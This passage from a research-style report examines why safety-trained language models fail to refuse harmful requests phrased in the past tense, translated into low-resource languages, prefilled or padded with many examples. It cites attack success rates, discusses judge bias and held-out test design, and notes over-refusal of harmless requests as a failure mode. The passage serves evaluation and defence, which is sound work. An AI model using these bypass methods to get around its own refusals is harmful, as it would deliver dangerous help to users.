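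This overlap made sense because OpenAI built the automatic tests to compare successive versions of a model during training, and a stable set of familiar prompts works well for that. It quickly shows whether a recent change made the model worse at refusing requests for illicit advice. But it is poorly suited to finding kinds of request that nobody has considered.

Developers relied on red-teaming to find failures that quantitative tests missed. Meta wrote that red-teamers' insights let it recognize and target specific patterns even when quantitative scores looked good. This sometimes worked very well. Meta's testers found that early versions of Llama 2 would refuse a direct request but comply when asked for a song or poem on the same subject. This failure was much like the past-tense one, and Meta says it improved the model before release.

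However, human testers can only try what occurs to them, and their time is limited. The 2024 survey *Large Language Model Safety* describes manual red-teaming as effective but expensive and slow, and cites Meta's months of work as an example. OpenAI chose its expert testers mainly for their knowledge of particular risks. It acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Knowing chemistry helps a tester judge whether an answer about it is dangerous, but gives them no particular reason to ask the question in another language, such as Hmong.

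Meta's measures of progress had the same limit. Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a violation, and for the 7B model this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. It also tested each new version on the prompts that had worked on earlier ones, and the new version rejected 90% of them on average. Both numbers improve when training blocks the methods that testers already use, but neither is affected by a method that no tester tries, such as putting a request in the past tense.

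Developers also added some features after designing their tests. This is documented for many-shot prompting. Anil and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, wrote that a seemingly harmless update such as a longer context window can open attack surfaces "unanticipated/unexplored by developers prior to deployment". They did not specify whether developers had overlooked the risk or had thought of it but not tested it. The context windows of early 2023 could hold only about 14 examples of the length Anil and colleagues used, so a test from that time could not have included a prompt with 256 of them.

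Anil and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training was enough to stop many-shot attacks with only a few examples, so a developer who tried five would have seen the model refuse and could reasonably have stopped testing. To catch the failure, someone had to repeat the test with longer prompts whenever the context window grew.

The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* describes evaluations and safeguards that OpenAI made specifically for image inputs when it let GPT-4 accept them. Longer prompts may have received less attention because, unlike images, they don't look like a new kind of input.

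The prefilling feature may have come too late for the tests, but this is only an inference, and a weak one for Llama 2, since anyone who downloaded the model could prefill its replies from the first day. The feature's timing cannot explain the failures with translation or the past tense.

### Explanations that remain inferences

Developers may have assumed that refusal would transfer to inputs they had not tested, and they had some grounds for this. OpenAI mentioned evidence of transfer between languages in a footnote, and Meta saw early on that Llama 2 could generalize from a few thousand demonstrations of safe replies.

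No developer wrote that it skipped a test because it expected transfer, so this explanation is an inference, though a plausible one, particularly for tense. People who recognize a harmful request in the present tense also recognize it at once in the past tense, and a tester could easily assume that a model would too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion make a related point, that language models can lack forms of generalization that people take for granted. Their example is the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that "B is A".

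Cost is a much weaker explanation. Yong and colleagues put the price of machine translation at two US cents per 1,000 characters. If an AdvBench request averages 80 characters, translating all 520 into one language costs about 83 cents. If the replies average 1,500 characters, translating them back costs about 16 dollars more. Twelve languages would cost about 200 dollars, and reading the 6,240 replies at one minute each would take about 100 hours. OpenAI had already translated a far longer test into 26 languages to measure GPT-4's knowledge.

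Testing long prompts takes more compute, but still little by a developer's standards. Sending 330 requests with 70,000 tokens of examples each would take about 23 million tokens, compared with the roughly two trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 2. Testing past-tense requests takes almost no compute, since a cheap model can reword them.

Developers also continued to neglect other languages after researchers had shown that the test was affordable. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, said that the vast majority of safety research had focused on English, particularly standard American English. The best multilingual safety evaluation the model's developers knew of used a dataset machine-translated from English. Cost may have limited expert red-teaming in dozens of languages, but developers could easily have afforded a rough first check.

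Low failure rates may also have given developers little reason to look further. No document confirms this, and several suggest that developers were less complacent than readers might infer from their headline figures. OpenAI wrote that its models remained "quite brittle" after training, and that collecting data from people who tried to get around the safeguards had not fully solved jailbreaking. Meta's testers were each still finding a violating prompt about once every two hours, so 350 of them working at the same time would find more than 150 an hour.

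A low failure rate may have had more influence on people outside the companies, who saw the score but had not attacked the model themselves. Yong and colleagues warned that benchmarks centred on English "may give a false sense of security". A low rate may also have affected priorities inside the companies, since a team with limited time will usually work first on the categories where its tests show the most failures, and tests can't show failures on kinds of input they don't include.

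Testers could have put harmful requests in the past tense from the start, at almost no cost, so neither cost nor new features can explain why they missed this failure. The remaining explanations are the overlap between training and test prompts, the habits of red-teamers, and perhaps an expectation that refusal would transfer to new phrasings. Tests probably missed many-shot prompting mainly because it became practical only as context windows grew.

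### Scores that improve after patching

A developer can also improve a model's score by training it against published attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared past-tense rewording with optimized suffixes, the strings of added text that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both attacks used the same 100 requests, and the table gives the results from the Llama-3 judge. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

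| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 47% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 65% |
| Average of the two | 47% | 33% |
| Higher of the two | 47% | 65% |

Anyone who tested only suffixes would have concluded that OpenAI had almost solved the problem between the two models. Adding the past tense to the test and taking an average still shows an improvement, from 47% to 33%. But a user who wants a harmful answer can choose the method that works best, and for that user the newer model was easier to exploit. The average and the maximum answer different questions:

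average rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

worst rate = the largest of r₁, r₂, … rₘ

where rᵢ is the attack success rate of method i. Patching one method lowers the average by up to rᵢ/m. It lowers the worst rate only if that method was the most successful, and then only as far as the next one on the list. Neither number includes methods that nobody has tried.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the fall from 47% to 1% as a sign that developers can patch known attacks and still leave a model open to new ones. They are inferring that OpenAI patched this particular attack. The suffixes had been optimized on Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues had suggested that this training was why such suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. GPT-4o may have resembled Vicuna less than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, in which case the suffixes would have lost their effect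 without anyone training the model to resist them.

The rise from 47% to 65% could also come from how the answers were judged. The Llama-3 judge looks for specific details, and more capable models tend to give more of them, so GPT-4o may not have been more likely to answer past-tense questions. Even so, its near-perfect resistance to suffixes did not predict how it would respond to past-tense questions.

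There is similar evidence for GPT-4 in 2023, when Yong and colleagues tested four published attacks alongside their translations. Encoded requests almost never worked, prompts that asked for a particular opening succeeded 2.5% of the time, and prompts that told the model to avoid the usual language of refusal succeeded 11.9% of the time. All three did far worse than plain requests in Zulu. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against both encoded text and requested openings.

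The fourth attack does not fit well with the idea that developers patch whatever becomes well known. This role-play prompt had the most votes on a public jailbreak website, and it still succeeded 55.8% of the time. OpenAI almost certainly knew about it. Either it was harder to patch than the others, or the low success rates for encoded text and requested openings had a cause other than patching.

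### What developers could have anticipated

A request can be reworded in endless ways, so no company can test them all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that no training set can include every rewording, so safety training has to generalize from a few examples of each harm.

Hindsight also makes the failures look more obvious than they were. Researchers publish the rewordings that work and rarely mention those that don't. Suppose there are 200 plausible kinds of unusual input, that four of them defeat a model's refusals, and that a developer tests 20 kinds chosen at random. The chance that it misses all four is

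(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 65%

Even after a fair amount of testing, the developer will probably find no way past the model's refusals. Its tests will seem careless a year later, when outsiders have found that prefilling, rephrasing, translation and many-shot prompts can all bypass those refusals.

This argument is strongest for the past tense. Before July 2024, little distinguished it from dozens of other small changes in grammar. A developer that tested future-tense questions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have seen nearly all of them fail to elicit harmful answers and might have concluded that tense didn't matter.

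The large number of possible attacks is a weaker explanation for why tests missed translation, prefilling and many-shot prompts, because developers already had reasons to test these three. Meta had called non-English prompts a well-known attack vector, and OpenAI knew that GPT-4 could answer questions in Swahili and Welsh. Anthropic itself documented and recommended prefilling. Many-shot prompting extended an attack that researchers had already published in a shorter form, and Wolf and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect that length would matter.

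Developers also deserve some credit for what they disclosed. OpenAI and Meta both said that their safety work was mainly in English, and Anthropic's own staff helped find and publish the weakness in Claude 2.0. But readers can't work out a failure rate from a company's statement that it has not tested something thoroughly. Someone who read OpenAI's footnote in 2023 could not have known whether to expect the 0.6% failure rate that Yong and colleagues later measured in Italian or the 53% they measured in Zulu.

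## Testing refusal on kinds of input left out of training

Developers cannot test refusal on every kind of input, but a held-out distribution test can show how well refusal generalizes beyond the training data. It takes more planning than testing another thousand direct English requests, because the developer has to decide before training which kinds of input to leave out.

### Building the test

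The developer starts by grouping possible changes to a request into families. One family might cover verb tense, and others might cover language, prompt length or any text already in the reply when the model starts writing. Each change should preserve the request's meaning, so that the model has as much reason to refuse the new version as the old one.

To test whether refusal extends to a kind of input, the developer has to leave every example of that kind out of refusal training. Unplanned examples can enter the data through red-teamers' prompts or recorded conversations, so the developer has to search for them. Pretraining data can still include that kind of input. For example, a model must have read some Zulu before it makes sense to test whether its refusals extend to Zulu.

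With four families, a developer could train four versions of a small model, each leaving out a different family, and a fifth version on all four as a control. If the control refuses past-tense requests and the version trained without them does not, the missing examples explain the failure. If both fail, the model may be unable to recognize such requests, or the training may be too weak. Five training runs would be very expensive for a leading model, so its developer would probably hold out a few families from a single run.

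How much the held-out inputs differ from the training inputs also matters. Refusal training tends to transfer better between related languages, so Czech is an easier test than Zulu for a model trained to refuse in Polish. For prompt length, the developer can hold out a range, for example by training on prompts with up to 50 examples and testing on prompts with 256.

Changing the form of a request can also distort its meaning. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts and their versions in nine other languages. The speakers found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model that explained how to warm a car would not be failing to refuse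 a harmful request.

Accurate translations can also change the request. The native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts whose difficulty differed unusually from that of the English versions, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned the FBI or used American ethnic slurs. In five of the 12, the request seemed different in the other language, for example less threatening or less specific.

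Long prompts and prefilled replies don't change the wording of the request, but they can make a model less competent, which may hide a failure to refuse. The developer can check for this by asking harmless questions in the same form.

Every version of a request, including the unchanged one, needs the same number of attempts at the same settings. Nguyen and colleagues showed why by comparing two attacks on Vicuna, one that wraps a request in fiction and one that rewrites it repeatedly. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, and the rewriting attack on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five replies per request, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend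 reporting the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

Repeating each prompt also makes the measurements more reliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed only in their underlying level of safety. That trait accounted for 24% of the variation in the results when each model answered each prompt once, and 73% when it answered ten times. In their real data, replies varied more between attempts in low-resource languages than in English, so a single attempt is less reliable in those languages.

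Finally, the test needs harmless requests changed in the same way. Suppose the developer that forbids soup recipes allows salad recipes, and left past-tense requests out of training. It then asks about soups and salads in both tenses. The table gives invented results for three models.

| Model | Gives soup recipe, direct | Gives soup recipe, past tense | Refuses salad recipe, direct | Refuses salad recipe, past tense |
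|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| B | 0% | 1% | 2% | 58% |
| C | 0% | 4% | 2% | 5% |

All three models look perfect on direct soup questions. Model A's refusals do not extend to the past tense. Model B refuses most past-tense questions about food, and would look like the best of the three without the last column. Model C has mostly learned the intended rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo became more like model B when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it to refuse past-tense requests.

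The requests labeled harmful need checking too. A judge model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses such a prompt gets credit for safety even though refusing was a mistake.

### What 330 clean results establish

The 0.9% limit for a clean score on 330 independent requests comes from a short calculation. If a model's true failure rate on requests of that kind is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

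(1 − p)³³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/330) ≈ 0.9%

A true rate above 0.9% would produce a clean result less than one time in 20.

The limit applies only to the kind of input in the sample. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to about zero percent of HEx-PHI prompts, but to 42.1% when the first five tokens of its reply were prefilled. If the limit had also covered prefilled replies, at most about three of the 330 should have been harmful, but about 139 were.

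The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. HEx-PHI has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, and a model that refuses one request about malware will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, where the model refuses either all or none of the requests in each category, there are only 11 independent observations, and the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. The limit for a real benchmark lies somewhere between 0.9% and 24%, so 0.9% is the most favourable reading of a perfect refusal score.

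### How much the judge changes the result

A held-out test compares failure rates across kinds of input, so the judge has to be about equally accurate on all of them. Souly and colleagues measured how far automatic judges depart from human opinion. Five hired labelers rated replies from four models to 60 forbidden requests, some of them altered by 17 jailbreak methods. The median rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was the reference for each of 1,361 replies. A judge's bias is then

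bias = average of (judge's score − human score)

The table shows five of the judges. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods matches the labelers' ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Judge | Bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Asking a model whether the reply refused | 0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
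| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching overstated attack success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the attacks backwards, because attacks that produced incoherent replies scored well when those replies contained no apology. The StrongREJECT rubric, which also scores how specific and convincing a reply is, had almost no bias. Since positive and negative errors cancel out in the bias, the rubric's average absolute error of 0.077 is a better measure of its accuracy.

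The team that designed the rubric also ran this comparison. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) later tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five judges that needed one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, was the most accurate. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies in the first set, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. JADES's developers built that set, but JADES also came first on the other one.

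The second set is the 330 replies that Huang and colleagues had used to check judges. People had labelled only 73 of them as successful attacks, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed with people on 78% of the replies. JailbreakBench's judge did only somewhat better, at 85.5%. Of the replies it counted as successes, people had labelled 35% as failures.

Mu used only English replies, a serious gap for anyone testing refusal in other languages. The choice of judge seems to matter most for translation. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, gave them to three small open-weight models, and counted a request as a success if the reply in any of the four languages passed. The success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.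 Translation ranked first of eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies are neither refusals nor answers, so the 96.0% is wrong as a measure of harmful help. The 2.7% is less certain, because nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human judgments of these replies. Tests of generalization work best when they count refusals, harmful answers and all other replies separately, as Yong and colleagues did for GPT-4.

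A judge that is less accurate on one kind of input can create a difference where none exists. If r is the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of them that the judge catches, and e the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful, then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × e

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time in both English and Zulu, and the judge catches 90% of them in each language. If the judge also wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies in English and 20% in Zulu, the measured rate of harmful answers will be 8.3% in English and 23.5% in Zulu. A reader would conclude that refusal had failed to transfer to Zulu, although the model behaved the same in both languages.

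Repeated attempts make at least one such error more likely. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in Mu's first set as successes. If that happened independently on each attempt, 20 failed attempts at a request would produce at least one false success 70% of the time. The error rate is probably lower for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. But a researcher who reports the best of 20 attempts should at least read the replies counted as successes.

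The remedy is to have people label a sample from each family. Zhang and colleagues did this for their judge, GPT-5.2, and found that it agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% to 96.6% of safe-or-unsafe decisions. Their sample had 300 replies, 30 per language, and for most languages the evaluation relied on Google Translate. That sample could reveal a judge that fails badly in Swahili, but not one that is a few percentage points less accurate in Swahili than in English.

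### Predicting failures in a language left out

Testing every prompt in every language is expensive, so it would help to predict some of the results. Zhang and colleagues tried this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of exam results. In their version the pupil is a language model, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability that model j replies safely to prompt i in language L is

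P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and

- θⱼ is the model's general safety;
- δⱼL is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English;
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γL is how much harder prompts are in language L overall;
- τᵢL is any extra difficulty of this particular prompt in language L;
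- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose the soup model has θ = 2, and the leek question has β = −1 and α = 1. The chance of a refusal in English is then σ(3), or 95%. In Zulu, suppose the model is slightly less safe (δ = −0.5), all prompts are slightly harder (γ = 0.5), and the word for "leek" is so rare that this prompt is harder still (τ = 1). The chance of a refusal falls to σ(1), or 73%. If the prompt named a common vegetable instead, τ would be zero and the chance would be 88%.

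These causes call for different repairs, and an overall failure rate would not distinguish them. When τ is large, it may help to examine one prompt and its translation. A strongly negative δ suggests that the model needs more refusal training in that language.

Separating the causes requires some assumptions. If every prompt became harder in Swahili by the same amount, either γ or all the values of τ could account for the change in the equation. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts whose behaviour varied least between languages, held their τ close to zero, and used a statistical method that favours small values of τ for the rest.

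They fitted the equation to 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings. To test it, they hid part of the data and predicted whether the hidden results were safe. They measured success by the AUC, or area under the curve, which has a simple meaning:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen safe result gets a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one

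Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three safe results have predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unsafe ones have 0.7 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one safe and one unsafe result. The safe result has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest with an AUC of 0.940. The best simple alternative, which looked up how often other models had replied safely to the same prompt in the same language, reached about 0.89. Random hiding is an easy test, because the remaining data still includes every language, prompt and model.

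They then hid one whole language at a time, and the AUC was 0.875. Without results from the hidden language, they couldn't estimate its γ, δ or τ, so the predictions relied on how safe each model was and how hard each prompt was in the other languages. The simple methods that relied on a language's past failure rate did no better than chance. Prompts that are hard to handle safely in some languages therefore tend to be hard in others, so a developer could use results from tested languages to decide which prompts to try first in a new one.

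An AUC measures only how well the predictions are ordered. If the equation halved every predicted chance of a safe reply, the AUC would stay the same, so an AUC of 0.875 does not show that the equation can forecast the failure rate in an untested language. "Held out" also has a narrower meaning here than in a held-out distribution test, because the researchers kept the language out of only their statistical fit, and the companies may well have used it in refusal training.

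The method did worse on new models. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole family of models, its AUC was 0.834, below the simple lookup's 0.863. A developer with an entirely new model would learn more from a table of other models' results than from the equation.

In the same data, the failure rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok failed on 22.0% of replies in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since only 2.2% of the Grok replies the researchers checked showed that it had misunderstood the prompt. Many individual prompts were still harder in other languages than the equation's general terms predicted, most often in Javanese and Swahili. These prompts were more often about theft or weapons than about abstract subjects such as discrimination.

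### What developers and outside testers report

Developers tested refusal in more ways in late 2026 than in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on challenging prompts, a fixed set of jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that develop over several turns. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI writes that it drew challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responded to these more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Publishing both results together makes it harder for a model like B in the soup example to appear safe.

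OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the models that ChatGPT adopted in October. 鲍 summarized its results for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI tested multi-turn jailbreaks at several limits on the attacker's effort, and both new models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every limit. On prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe refusal, up from 0.954. On prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, it scored 0.971, up from 0.945.

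These scores show progress, but they are little evidence of how well refusal transfers to kinds of input left out of training. In both documents, the chapters on model safety and robustness have no heading for language, tense, prompt length or prefilled replies. The broader test sets may include such prompts, but the documents don't report those results separately. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes tests in five less common languages (Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba), but OpenAI designed those tests to measure reading comprehension and reasoning.

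Anthropic has reported on one of the four families, in its June 2026 comparison of prefilling on Mythos 5 and other recent Claude models.

A report of a refusal test also has to state which safeguards were switched on, because only refusals by the model itself are evidence about how refusal generalizes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

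Outside testers have assessed multilingual safety as a separate category. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) ranks seven leading models separately on ordinary benchmarks, known jailbreaks, multilingual safety and compliance.

Outsiders can't reliably test a commercial model on kinds of input left out of its training, because they don't know what the developer trained it on. A model that refuses harmful requests in Hausa may have generalized from English or may have seen thousands of refusals in Hausa. The developer could settle this by publishing a list of the languages, tenses, prompt lengths and reply states (empty or already begun) in its refusal training, without releasing the prompts.

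OpenAI published something similar on September 9, 2026, when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card to state which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. These evaluations test the model's own conduct, such as whether it obeys restrictions, rather than its refusals. OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is also true of refusal.

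### When a held-out family stops being held out

A developer that finds a failure on a kind of input held out of training should repair it. But once it has trained the model to refuse harmful questions phrased in the past tense, that phrasing is part of the training distribution. A lower failure rate on new past-tense questions then shows that the repair worked, but it is no longer evidence of how the model would handle a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

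This happens to outside tests as well. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused on one of the group's tests with OpenAI's outer filters switched off. SecureBio reported this and then received an updated version, which refused every request. The second result shows an improvement on that test, but a different test would be needed to find out whether the improvement extends further.

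Using a family to choose between versions of a model also makes the failure rate measured on it unreliable. Suppose a developer has ten versions, all with a true failure rate of 10% on past-tense requests, and tests each on 100 of them. By chance alone, the best version will typically show a rate of about 5% or 6%. If the developer releases that version, the reported rate will be too low, even though the training data contained no past-tense requests. A developer can avoid this by using some families to choose between versions and saving others for a single test at the end.

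Once an attack is published, developers can train on it, so testers can no longer assume that its kind of input was left out of training. Any model trained after July 2024 may have learned from past-tense examples, so a low failure rate on them could reflect either that training or refusal that generalized from other examples. A high failure rate is still informative, because it means that refusal did not generalize to the past tense and that the developer did not fix the problem. The tests of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in December 2025 were useful for this reason.

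New families of input are much harder to find than new prompts. The confidence limit calculated for 330 requests can also be calculated for families. Suppose a developer could draw families at random from all the kinds of input that users might try, and the model passed on every one. After four families, the share of all families on which the model fails could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. If the developer had used one of the four to repair the model, only three would count, and the limit would be 63%. Lowering it to 14% would take 20 families that had not been used for repair.
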